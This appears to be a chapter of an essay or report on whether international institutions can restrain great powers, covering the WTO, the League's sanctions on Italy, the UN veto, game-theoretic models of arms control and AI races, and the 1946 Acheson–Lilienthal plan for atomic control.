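The World Trade Organization, whose leading founder was the United States, is a fair test of how far such restraint reaches. In 2003 its appeal judges ruled that American tariffs on steel were illegal, and the European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on about two billion dollars' worth of American goods. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs within weeks. This is evidence against both the capture claim and the coercion claim, since an institution ruled against its strongest founder and the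 threat of penalties short of war seems to have worked. The evidence is not conclusive, because American manufacturers that bought steel also wanted the tariffs gone, and Bush said the tariffs had already achieved their purpose. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear cases.

Ikenberry's bargain therefore seems real but revocable. The United States accepted limits on matters of moderate importance, and disabled the court when successive US governments decided it had gone too far. It accepted much weaker limits on war. It kept a veto in the UN Security Council, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Council's authorisation.

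### Hamilton on giving orders to states

The coercion claim is older than realism as a school. In 1787 the United States was a loose confederation whose Congress could demand soldiers and money from the states but could not raise either from citizens directly. Alexander Hamilton, campaigning for a new constitution under the pen name Publius, blamed the confederation's failures on making laws for governments instead of for individuals.

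Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 15* that a law without a penalty for disobedience is only advice. A government can impose penalties through courts or by armed force. Courts can punish only individuals, so a union that can give orders only to its member states must respond to each breach with war or do nothing. Hamilton accepted alliances for limited purposes, as long as everyone understood that they depended on good faith, but he objected to calling them governments.

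Hamilton then argued in *The Federalist 16* that if the union did try force, it would rarely face only one defaulting state. Others in breach of the same rule would join that state for protection, and a large state could also win over compliant neighbours. Foreign powers would be glad to help them. He expected the first such war to end the union. But he thought the union more likely to collapse without a war, as obedient states copied the disobedient ones instead of fighting them. It would often be impossible to tell whether a state that failed to pay was unwilling or unable. He added that confederations had seldom tried coercion except against their weaker members.

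Hamilton's remedy was to make laws that applied directly to citizens and have ordinary courts enforce them. The advantage was partly political. When a union depends on state governments to carry out its laws, they can defeat a measure by doing nothing or by pretending to comply. When the law applies directly to individuals, a state has to resist openly to stop it, and its own judges and people may not go along. The European Union has partly adopted this approach. Keohane and Martin cite research showing that its Court of Justice, with the help of lawyers and judges in the member states, turned the founding treaties into something close to a constitution.

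Applying law to individuals does not always keep member states from rebelling. Federal law had applied to individual Americans for more than seventy years when eleven states left the union in 1860 and 1861 and then fought it. Hamilton had conceded that no form of government can always prevent conflicts on that scale. A technology authority might likewise issue orders directly to companies and laboratories, but a great power's police and courts would have to enforce those orders, or at least not obstruct them. If the government itself ran the forbidden project, punishing the people responsible would differ very little from punishing the state.

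Hamilton also left out penalties stronger than a court order but milder than war. He did not discuss cutting off trade, perhaps because the American states did not yet have economies that an embargo could cripple. The League of Nations later tried cutting off trade with a great power.

### The League's sanctions on Italy

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League, in October 1935. Article 16 of the League's Covenant treated a member's going to war in breach of its promises as an act of war against all the other members, and required them to cut off trade and finance with it at once. But in 1921 the members had agreed that each would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, and that sanctions could begin gradually. The League therefore had the same problem Hamilton had described, because it could act only through governments that were free to hold back.

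The response was still faster and broader than a realist might have predicted. Within days the League's Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and some fifty governments agreed to act. From 18 November they stopped selling arms to Italy, refused it loans, banned imports of its goods and stopped exporting certain materials to it, including rubber, tin and nickel. The export ban covered aluminium, which Italy had plenty of, but not oil, coal or steel. Britain, which controlled the Suez Canal, let Italian troopships keep using it.

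Oil was the omission that mattered most, because Italy's army could not fight without it and Italy produced almost none. The League left it out partly because the United States was not a member, and American companies could have replaced the missing supplies. A League committee reported in February 1936 that an embargo would take effect in about three and a half months if the Americans kept their sales to the normal level. League members also feared war, because Mussolini had let it be known that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. The British navy expected to win such a war but did not want to lose ships that it might need against Japan or Germany. The French government hoped to keep Italy as an ally against Germany and had little wish to fight for Ethiopia.

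In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini a large part of Ethiopia. The plan leaked, the British public was outraged, and Hoare resigned, but the League never imposed the oil embargo. German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, which made Britain and France even less willing to quarrel with Italy. Italy captured the Ethiopian capital in May, and the League ended the sanctions in July.

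Mearsheimer counts this as one of six serious tests that the League faced in the 1930s, and it failed them all. He lists nine conditions that collective security has to meet, and several were not met here. Britain and France wanted to stay on good terms with the aggressor, and each hoped the other would bear most of the risk. Both had also joined the League because they hated war, so they were reluctant to threaten one. The League had done better in the 1920s, when it settled a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands and helped to get Greek, Italian and Yugoslav troops out of Albania. But when France occupied the Ruhr in 1923, the French threatened to leave the League if it even considered the matter.

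The Italian case supports the capture claim better than the coercion claim. Two powerful members decided how hard the League would press Italy, based on their own needs in Europe. No one knows whether a full embargo would have stopped Italy. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini said in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Mussolini had motives to exaggerate the danger, but his remark is still a reason not to treat the failure of weak sanctions as proof that strong ones could not work. Realists also contributed to the outcome. Those in the foreign policy establishments of the 1930s opposed collective security and so helped to weaken the League, according to the historian Lucian Ashworth, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites.

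### The veto and the missing army

The governments that designed the United Nations wanted a stronger body than the League, so they gave its Security Council the power to order sanctions and military action that bind every member. They also made sure the Council could not use this power against them. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a decision on anything except procedure needs the agreement of all five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but it can still veto sanctions or force.

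Each of the great powers had its own reasons for demanding the veto. The American Senate had kept the United States out of the League, and President Roosevelt's government did not expect senators to accept a body that could send Americans to war without their country's consent. The League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland, and Stalin expected to be in the minority again. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller states led by Australia tried to narrow the veto. The sponsoring powers replied that they would have to do most of the fighting and could not be obliged to act on a decision they opposed. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the smaller states that if they defeated the veto they would also have torn up the Charter, and he tore up a copy in front of them. The smaller states gave in, facing a choice close to the one in Gruber's model, since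 the great powers could have built a security organisation without them.

The Charter also provided for a UN military force. Under Article 43, members were to sign agreements placing national troops at the Council's disposal, and a committee of the permanent members' military chiefs would direct them. The committee reported in 1947 that it could not agree on several basic points. The Soviet Union wanted the five permanent members to contribute equal forces of each kind, while the Western powers wanted each to contribute what it was best at, which would have meant the United States supplying most of the air and sea forces. They also disagreed about where the forces should be based. The committee gave up the following year, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. Even if the force had been created, the Council could not have used it against a permanent member, because that member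 would have vetoed the order.

The UN Security Council has no troops of its own, so it authorizes willing states to fight. It did so over Korea in 1950, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and again after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. In both wars the United States led the coalition and supplied most of the foreign forces. Mearsheimer notes that the coalition for Kuwait took more than six months to assemble, so a country that expects an invasion cannot count on such help arriving in time.

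### How the permanent members have used the veto

By the start of 2026 the Soviet Union and Russia had together cast more than 120 vetoes and the United States more than 80. Britain had cast about 30, and China and France about 20 or fewer each. The exact totals depend on how one counts votes on amendments and on admitting new members. Britain and France have not used the veto since 1989.

Veto totals are a poor measure of influence. The United States cast no vetoes until 1970, because for most of the earlier period it had a friendly majority and did not need them. It began using the veto often after decolonisation changed the membership. A permanent member can also stop a proposal by saying it would veto it, and voting records do not show how often this happens. American aid tends to rise for countries that hold one of the ten rotating seats, so influence over the Council does not depend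 on the veto alone.

In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. Between October 2023 and September 2025 the United States vetoed six drafts on the fighting in Gaza, the last of which all 14 other members supported. In November 2025 the Council approved an international force for Gaza based on an American plan, with Russia and China abstaining. As the capture claim predicts, the Council acts when the leading powers want it to or do not mind, and does nothing when one of them objects strongly.

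Since 2022 the General Assembly has met after each veto to debate it. The debate causes the vetoing state some embarrassment but carries no penalty. Abolishing the veto would require amending the Charter, and every permanent member would have to ratify the amendment.

Some scholars think the veto is useful. Inis Claude, who sympathised with collective security but doubted it could work, argued that the UN's designers deliberately made the Security Council powerless in a serious clash between great powers, because a majority vote for war against one of them might start the kind of war the UN was created to prevent. On this view, a deadlocked Council is the lesser evil, and a state that can block decisions also has less reason to leave. Germany, Japan and Italy left the League of Nations, but no permanent member of the Council has left the UN.

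The need to prevent war between the United Nations and a powerful state justifies only a narrower veto than the one that exists. It might require letting Russia veto military action against itself, but not the admission of new members or inquiries into an ally's conduct. Russia has vetoed more than a dozen drafts on Syria, many of which involved no use of force against anyone. The same distinction came up over the American plan for atomic control, which would have removed the veto over punishments for violators. The Soviet Union refused.

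### Dangers that the powerful also fear

Capture by powerful states would not matter much if those states wanted the danger controlled anyway. In 2004 the Security Council unanimously ordered every state to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. All five permanent members had nuclear weapons, and the resolution did not require them to give up any. Still, a single vote bound every state to act against a danger that nearly everyone faced. Some governments complained that a council of fifteen had legislated for the whole world. No great power had to be coerced, though, because none wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons.

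The campaign against smallpox shows what such an arrangement can achieve and its limits. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed eradication and donated vaccine, the United States supplied money and staff, and the World Health Organization coordinated the work, declaring the disease eradicated in 1980. The only official stocks of the virus are now in one American and one Russian laboratory, and the organisation's member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy them. The Soviet Union had also been secretly producing smallpox as a weapon. The two strongest states cooperated against an infection that could reach their own people, but kept the option of studying or misusing the virus.

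A captured institution is therefore most useful when the danger comes from weaker states, private groups or nature. If the danger comes from what the great powers are building, the institution has to restrain the states that control it. Realists do not rule this out. Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can strike deals that roughly reflect their relative power and ease their fears of cheating, and cites Cold War arms control agreements as an example. He also describes the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers that had defeated Napoleon coordinated their policies without any authority above them. It worked fairly well from 1815 to 1823, then weakened as the powers fell out, and collapsed with the Crimean War.

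Whether the leading developers of a dangerous technology could form something similar depends on what they fear. A country has a reason to accept limits if an accident would devastate whichever country caused it, even if a rival gains a little more from the deal, but not if the technology is a weapon that would mainly hurt the rival. Many technologies carry both dangers, and a government that trusts its own engineers may expect any accident to happen in the rival country. Even when the leaders do agree, states that catch up later will ask why they should obey rules written to suit someone else. Carr argued that the leaders would have to offer these states a better deal. The permanent members of the Security Council, a list unchanged since 1945, have so far shown little interest in doing so.

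## What game theory shows about agreements between rivals

Whether the leading developers of a dangerous technology could keep an agreement depends largely on what each would gain by breaking it. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It assigns each side a number, called a payoff, for every outcome, and works out what self-interested players would do. One consistent model in which selfish rivals keep a deal is enough to refute the claim that anarchy, the absence of a government above states, makes such deals impossible. But the payoffs are assumptions. Fearon (1998) complains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that most of the argument in this field goes into choosing the payoffs, on which the theory offers no guidance.

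### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two states have agreed to stop developing a weapon, and each must decide whether to comply or secretly cheat. The table gives one state's payoffs in two well-known games, and the rival's payoffs mirror them.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state cheats, the rival complies (T) | 5 | 3 |
| Both comply (R) | 3 | 4 |
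| Both cheat (P) | 1 | 2 |
| The state complies, the rival cheats (S) | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by cheating, whatever its rival does. If the rival complies, a state scores 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If the rival cheats, it scores 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Both states therefore cheat and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had complied.

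The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a small animal alone. In this game, a state prefers to comply if its rival does, and the obstacle is mistrust. If the state thinks its rival will comply with probability q, complying is worth 4q and cheating is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Complying is better only if q is above two thirds.

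An arms race resembles the prisoner's dilemma if each side would rather have the weapon alone than have neither side build it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists the factors that determine this for AI: the value of winning the race, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and the chance that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 2, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 15% chance of catastrophe and the first defector otherwise wins 90% of the time, defecting is worth 0.85 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.53, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of catastrophe rises above 44%, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by keeping the agreement as long as the other does. The same happens if the chance of catastrophe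 stays at 15% but the rival notices the defection so quickly that the defector's chance of winning falls to 50%, because defecting is then worth only 0.85.

Small changes in the assumptions can therefore reverse the forecast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the value of not racing from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation may make military escalation less likely, and concludes that the incentives favour cooperation. Readers who doubt that cooperation has this effect have no reason to accept the higher value. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition between the United States and China is a stag hunt, because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it and both gain by avoiding dangerous mistakes. Their argument is plausible for commercial AI but less so for a military lead, which only one side can have.

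Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) raises another problem for the hopeful view. Two states in a true stag hunt should easily be able to agree to cooperate by talking. If they talk and still race, either at least one prefers racing or neither can tell what the other prefers.

### Relative gains

Realists object that payoffs like these leave out the fear of a rival growing stronger. In 1988, Joseph Grieco expressed this fear in the formula U = V − k(W − V), where U is what a deal is worth to a state, V is what the state gains, W is what its rival gains, and k measures how much the gap matters to the state. If the state gains 3 and its rival gains 5, the deal is worth 3 − 2k. The state refuses if k is greater than 1.5, because the deal's worth is then negative.

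A much smaller k can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, a state that cheats a compliant rival gets 3 while the rival gets 0, so Grieco's formula raises the value of cheating to 3 + 3k. Mutual compliance stays at 4 because both states get the same payoff. Once k exceeds one third, cheating a compliant rival is better than complying.

The obvious remedy is to share the gains equally. If each state gets 4 of the 8 points, both accept the deal at any value of k. Equal shares are harder to arrange when the deal is to stop work on a technology in which one state leads, because the leader gives up an existing advantage while the follower gives up only the chance to catch up.

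*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a similar formula for AI. A country's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and the paper concludes that both sides will cut their work on safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster. Without that harm, two equal rivals with a ψ below 1 both gain security by racing, so there is no dilemma for a treaty to solve.

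Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two rivals but finds that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows. Suppose a state compares itself with the average of four others. If it gains 3 from a deal, its partner gains 5 and the other three gain nothing, the average gain for the others is 1.25, so the deal improves the state's relative position. In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered another proof that did not need those assumptions. For frontier AI, the two-state case is the better guide as long as the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

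Robert Powell asked why states should care whether a rival gains more than they do. In his 1991 model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that gets ahead can use its new strength to attack. If war would do little damage, unequal gains now threaten a state's survival later, and cooperation fails. If war would be very destructive, unequal gains pose little danger and the states can cooperate. Two nuclear powers might therefore tolerate unequal gains from trade but not from a technology that could disarm one of them.

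The evidence from trade fits Powell's view. Fearon reexamined Grieco's case, the talks between the United States and the European Community on non-tariff trade barriers. Both sides bargained hard for advantage, but he found little evidence that either feared later military threats or economic extortion. Hard bargaining over shares can look like a concern for relative gains when each side just wants more for itself.

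### What repetition can enforce

Rivals usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats now can lose its rival's cooperation later. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a state puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If both sides always comply, the state gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats, it gets T once and then P every year, because its rival stops complying. That is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

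R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Two states that value next year at least half as much as this year can keep the agreement with no authority above them.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the rival takes five years to notice cheating, the cheater collects the temptation payoff T five times, and the discount factor δ must be at least 0.87 for the agreement to hold. Fearon finds the same pattern in a more general model, and adds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them.

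All this assumes that the victim of cheating can still retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game does not help them, because the one who is cheated dies and cannot retaliate.

A technology that could give a cheater a lasting lead changes the formula in the same way. Suppose cheating has a probability q of winning a lead worth L in every later year, and otherwise leads to P as before. The average payoff in later years is E = qL + (1 − q)P, and the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − E). Let L be 5. If q is 25%, E is 2 and δ must be at least 0.67. If q is 50%, E is 3 and δ would have to be 1, which means a state would have to care about the distant future as much as the present. For any higher q, no amount of patience is enough, and patience even makes cheating more attractive,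 because a state that cares about the future also values a permanent lead highly.

The agreement then depends on catching a cheater before its lead is secure. Suppose compliance is worth 30 to a state, undetected cheating 100 and detected cheating 10. If p is the probability of detection in time, cheating is worth on average 100(1 − p) + 10p, or 100 − 90p. Complying is the better choice only if p is at least 70/90, about 78%. If undetected cheating were worth 300, p would have to be at least about 93%.

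Harsher punishment would reduce the need for inspection. If a state caught cheating ended up with −50 instead of 10, a 47% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If the coercion claim is right, a treaty between great powers cannot rely on such punishments, so it needs better inspection than a treaty among weak states with the same temptation to cheat.

### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

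War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article, Fearon asked why states still fight. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between states that understand each other perfectly.

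Suppose, for example, that two states share something worth 1 a year, and each values every year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war would take all of it. One state is declining. It has a 50% chance of winning today and would lose 2 from the fighting, win or lose, so attacking now is worth 3. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 30%, and attacking will be worth only 1. From then on, its rival will offer it terms worth no more than 1. Even if the rival gives up everything this year, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, to the declining state, so it attacks now.

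Both states would have preferred to war a permanent split that gave the declining state 40% a year, which is worth 4 to it. The rising state could promise this, but both sides know that next year it would be strong enough to demand better terms. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. He notes that German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing power, though he thinks this made them more willing to risk war and did not cause it alone.

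An advantage to striking first can have a similar effect. If it is large enough compared with the costs of war, no division of what is in dispute will persuade both sides to hold back. Powell (2006) showed that the commitment problems Fearon described share a mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If the shift were slower, and the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45%, peace could be worth as much as 3.25 to that state, and it would have no reason to attack.

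A rising power about to gain a decisive advantage might prefer to grow more slowly if the alternative is a preventive attack. This gives it a selfish reason to accept limits, which weakens the consent claim. Fearon points to an older practice in European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what would happen if the United States seemed likely to obtain AI that let it overpower its rivals. It could promise not to threaten their survival, but they might not believe it. The penalties that make promises credible today, such as a damaged reputation, might look trivial beside the gains from dominance. And a sincere government might be replaced or change its mind once it had so much power. Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise is hard to make if everyone is certain the advantage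 is coming. It becomes easier if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible or expect it to be temporary, because the promise then has to remove only part of their fear.

### A long future hardens bargaining

States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and there are usually many possible treaties. Fearon's 1998 article covers bargaining and enforcement in a single model. Two states prefer either of two treaties to none, but each prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and until one does, both are worse off than they would be under either treaty.

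A state that cares more about the future is more likely to keep a treaty, but it also has more reason to hold out for good terms, because it will live with them for a long time. In one of Fearon's examples, states that discount the future by 10% a year take an average of one year to agree in the equilibrium with the most delay. His formula implies that halving the discount rate to 5% doubles the average delay to two years. The result is less certain when states can offer compromises between their preferred treaties, since some bargaining models then predict immediate agreement.

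World trade talks fit the pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only shortly before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out in 1967. Two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, negotiators let several such deadlines pass while the United States and Europe each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

Fearon also warns that the negotiations on record are not representative. Governments have little reason to bargain seriously over a treaty they think nobody could enforce, so these negotiations come mostly from fields where enforcement looked possible. In other fields, he expects vague declarations, discussions of how to make monitoring work, or no talks at all. Governments that do not bargain seriously over a dangerous technology may therefore see benefits in a treaty but doubt that they could detect cheating.

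### Inspection that reveals too much

States often do not let in inspectors who could detect cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why, using a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race than to keep the deal.

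To illustrate the trade-off with the earlier example, suppose the treaty needs a 78% chance of detecting a violation, and satellites and spies provide only 50%. Inspectors could make up the difference, but if any inspection that raises the chance above 70% would also show the rival where to strike, no deal is possible. A sensor that raised the chance to 80% without exposing anything else would make a deal possible.

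Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off, a deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow enough inspection to make cheating no longer worthwhile. Fear of cheating therefore does not fully explain why arms control is rare, since it leaves open why states refuse the inspection that would remove that fear.

Their historical cases vary in how much inspections would have revealed to rivals. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because that would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. Saddam had stopped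 his weapons programmes by 1996 but feared, with some reason, that the inspections would help the United States to overthrow him.

The Cold War provides closer comparisons, because the same two rivals sometimes failed to agree and later succeeded. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides signed the ban in 1987, after American officials designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of other missiles made there.

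Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows how important the cases are, but not that the trade-off caused 40% of all arming, since other obstacles were also present. The paired cases are better evidence of the trade-off's effect, although relations between the superpowers also improved before 1972 and again before 1987.

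AI looks like a hard case for this theory. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and when it is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Both are true of AI. The data centres that inspectors would visit may also hold commercial and military secrets.

Coe and Vaynman assume that enough access can always reveal cheating, which may not hold for AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a handful can run the finished model. Inspectors could look for large training projects, but even unlimited access may not prove that a state has deleted every copy of a model it already has. Barnett also cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability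 falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An inspection system that catches 80% of violations today could soon catch far fewer.

A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying could avoid the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman think this could work in principle, but both sides would have to trust the inspector to be competent and impartial. The capture claim raises the same difficulty for any international institution. Devices built into AI chips might report compliance without human inspectors, but the rivals would still have to trust the devices.

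### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

The economist Scott Barrett studied treaties on shared resources, which must be self-enforcing because no third party can make countries obey them. His 1994 paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. His later paper *A Theory of International Co-operation* concluded that all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are small.

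Suppose each of 100 countries can pay 10 to cut pollution, and each cut gives every country, including the one that pays, a benefit of 4. No country would do this alone. Three could agree to, because each would receive 12 and pay 10. If one of them left, the other two would lose money and stop, so all three have a reason to stay. But a fourth country would gain 12 by staying out and only 6 by joining, because it would receive 16 and pay 10. The treaty therefore stops at three members, each with a net gain of 2, although every country would have a net gain of 390 if all 100 took part.

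Now suppose the benefit to each country is only 0.101. The treaty leaves its members better off only if all 100 countries take part, so each country knows that the treaty would collapse if it stayed out. All of them join, but each gains just 0.1. A treaty with nearly universal membership may therefore require or achieve very little.

The small number of members is encouraging for a treaty on frontier AI, which might need only a few countries at first. But the countries outside Barrett's agreements only benefit without contributing, while a country outside an AI treaty could overtake the members and give them a reason to leave. The founders would therefore have to worry about any country able to catch up.

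### Models of AI races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early and influential model of an AI race, as a technical report in 2013. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival.

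When two teams know each other's capability, the leader can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it were any safer, the follower would do better to overtake it by taking bigger risks. With a lead of 0.5 and the maximum enmity of 1, safety is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the danger. If the teams are level, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because uncertain teams do not know how much safety they must give up to win.

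*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. Nobody can order them to stop, and a catastrophe can be worse for a state than losing to its rival. The model has four possible situations. In the first, both states pause whatever the other does, and in the second, both race. In the third, each is willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A larger prize for the winner makes racing more likely, as does greater certainty that superintelligence is possible.

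The 15% risk of catastrophe matters a great deal. Suppose, as a simplification, that victory is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −C. If two equal rivals both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory later, worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and pausing is better if C is above about 2.3. If a government puts the risk at 1%, pausing is better only if C is above 49. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, but a state's behaviour depends on what its leaders believe.

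In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that continuously adjust their speed in response to each other, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable but pacing is, meaning that the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits for the research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing more likely.

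Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which should make pacing easier. But in their model, a company that falls behind can always keep going and catch up later. If a lead in AI allowed one state to disarm or conquer the other, the two would be more like Fearon's gunslingers, and the threat to resume racing would come too late.

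The two race models seem to conflict on openness because their players can do different things with what they learn. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more about a rival is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can slow down when the other does and speed up when it does not. They found that hiding new capabilities makes this pacing harder, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. Rivals are therefore more likely to benefit from seeing each other's progress if they can also change course in response.

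## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1944 to 1949

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and put the factories that made them under an international authority, provided that no other country built its own. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested a bomb in August 1949. This plan is the closest historical test of an international authority over a dangerous technology, because the leading state itself proposed one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about newer technologies such as AI.

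### From Bohr's warning to a UN commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control before anyone had built a bomb. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start talks, because he expected an arms race. Neither took his advice, and Churchill thought him close to committing a crime. That September, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that another country could catch up within four years.

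After Hiroshima the idea became official policy. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it in January 1946, with the eleven Security Council countries and Canada as members. The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position, and the committee asked five consultants, chaired by the public administrator David Lilienthal, to design a plan.

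### The Acheson–Lilienthal design

The consultants first considered the obvious plan, a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that making a bomb and generating atomic power require mostly the same steps. Both need uranium mines, refineries, and plants that produce fissionable material, the uranium-235 or plutonium whose atoms split and release energy. An inspector in a lawful plant would therefore have to work out what its owner intended. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people of every rank. The consultants doubted that able scientists would accept such dreary work, or that people who did no research could recognise a new kind of factory.

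Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, separation plants and large reactors, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still run small research reactors and, in time, some power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority.

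This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a uranium mine run by anyone else is a violation, and nobody has to prove that its owner wants a bomb. The plan still required access to every country, because the Authority's geologists would have to survey each one for uranium and keep the right to return. The consultants also suggested that an international court might ask a country to open a suspicious site if the Authority convinced the court.

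The Authority would have almost no force of its own. The consultants accepted that it could not defend a plant against the country where the plant stood, and that any UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, other countries would have similar ones on their own. In effect, they accepted the coercion claim and designed the plan around it. The Authority would give an early warning, and other states would have to decide how to respond.

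Some of the report's science was wrong. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would make the fuel useless for bombs unless someone went to great effort to remove it. Other scientists criticised this idea almost at once, and it never worked as hoped. The report also described reproducing the sun's fusion of light atoms on Earth as impossible for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The mistake about fusion would have mattered less than the one about denaturing, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered both weapons.

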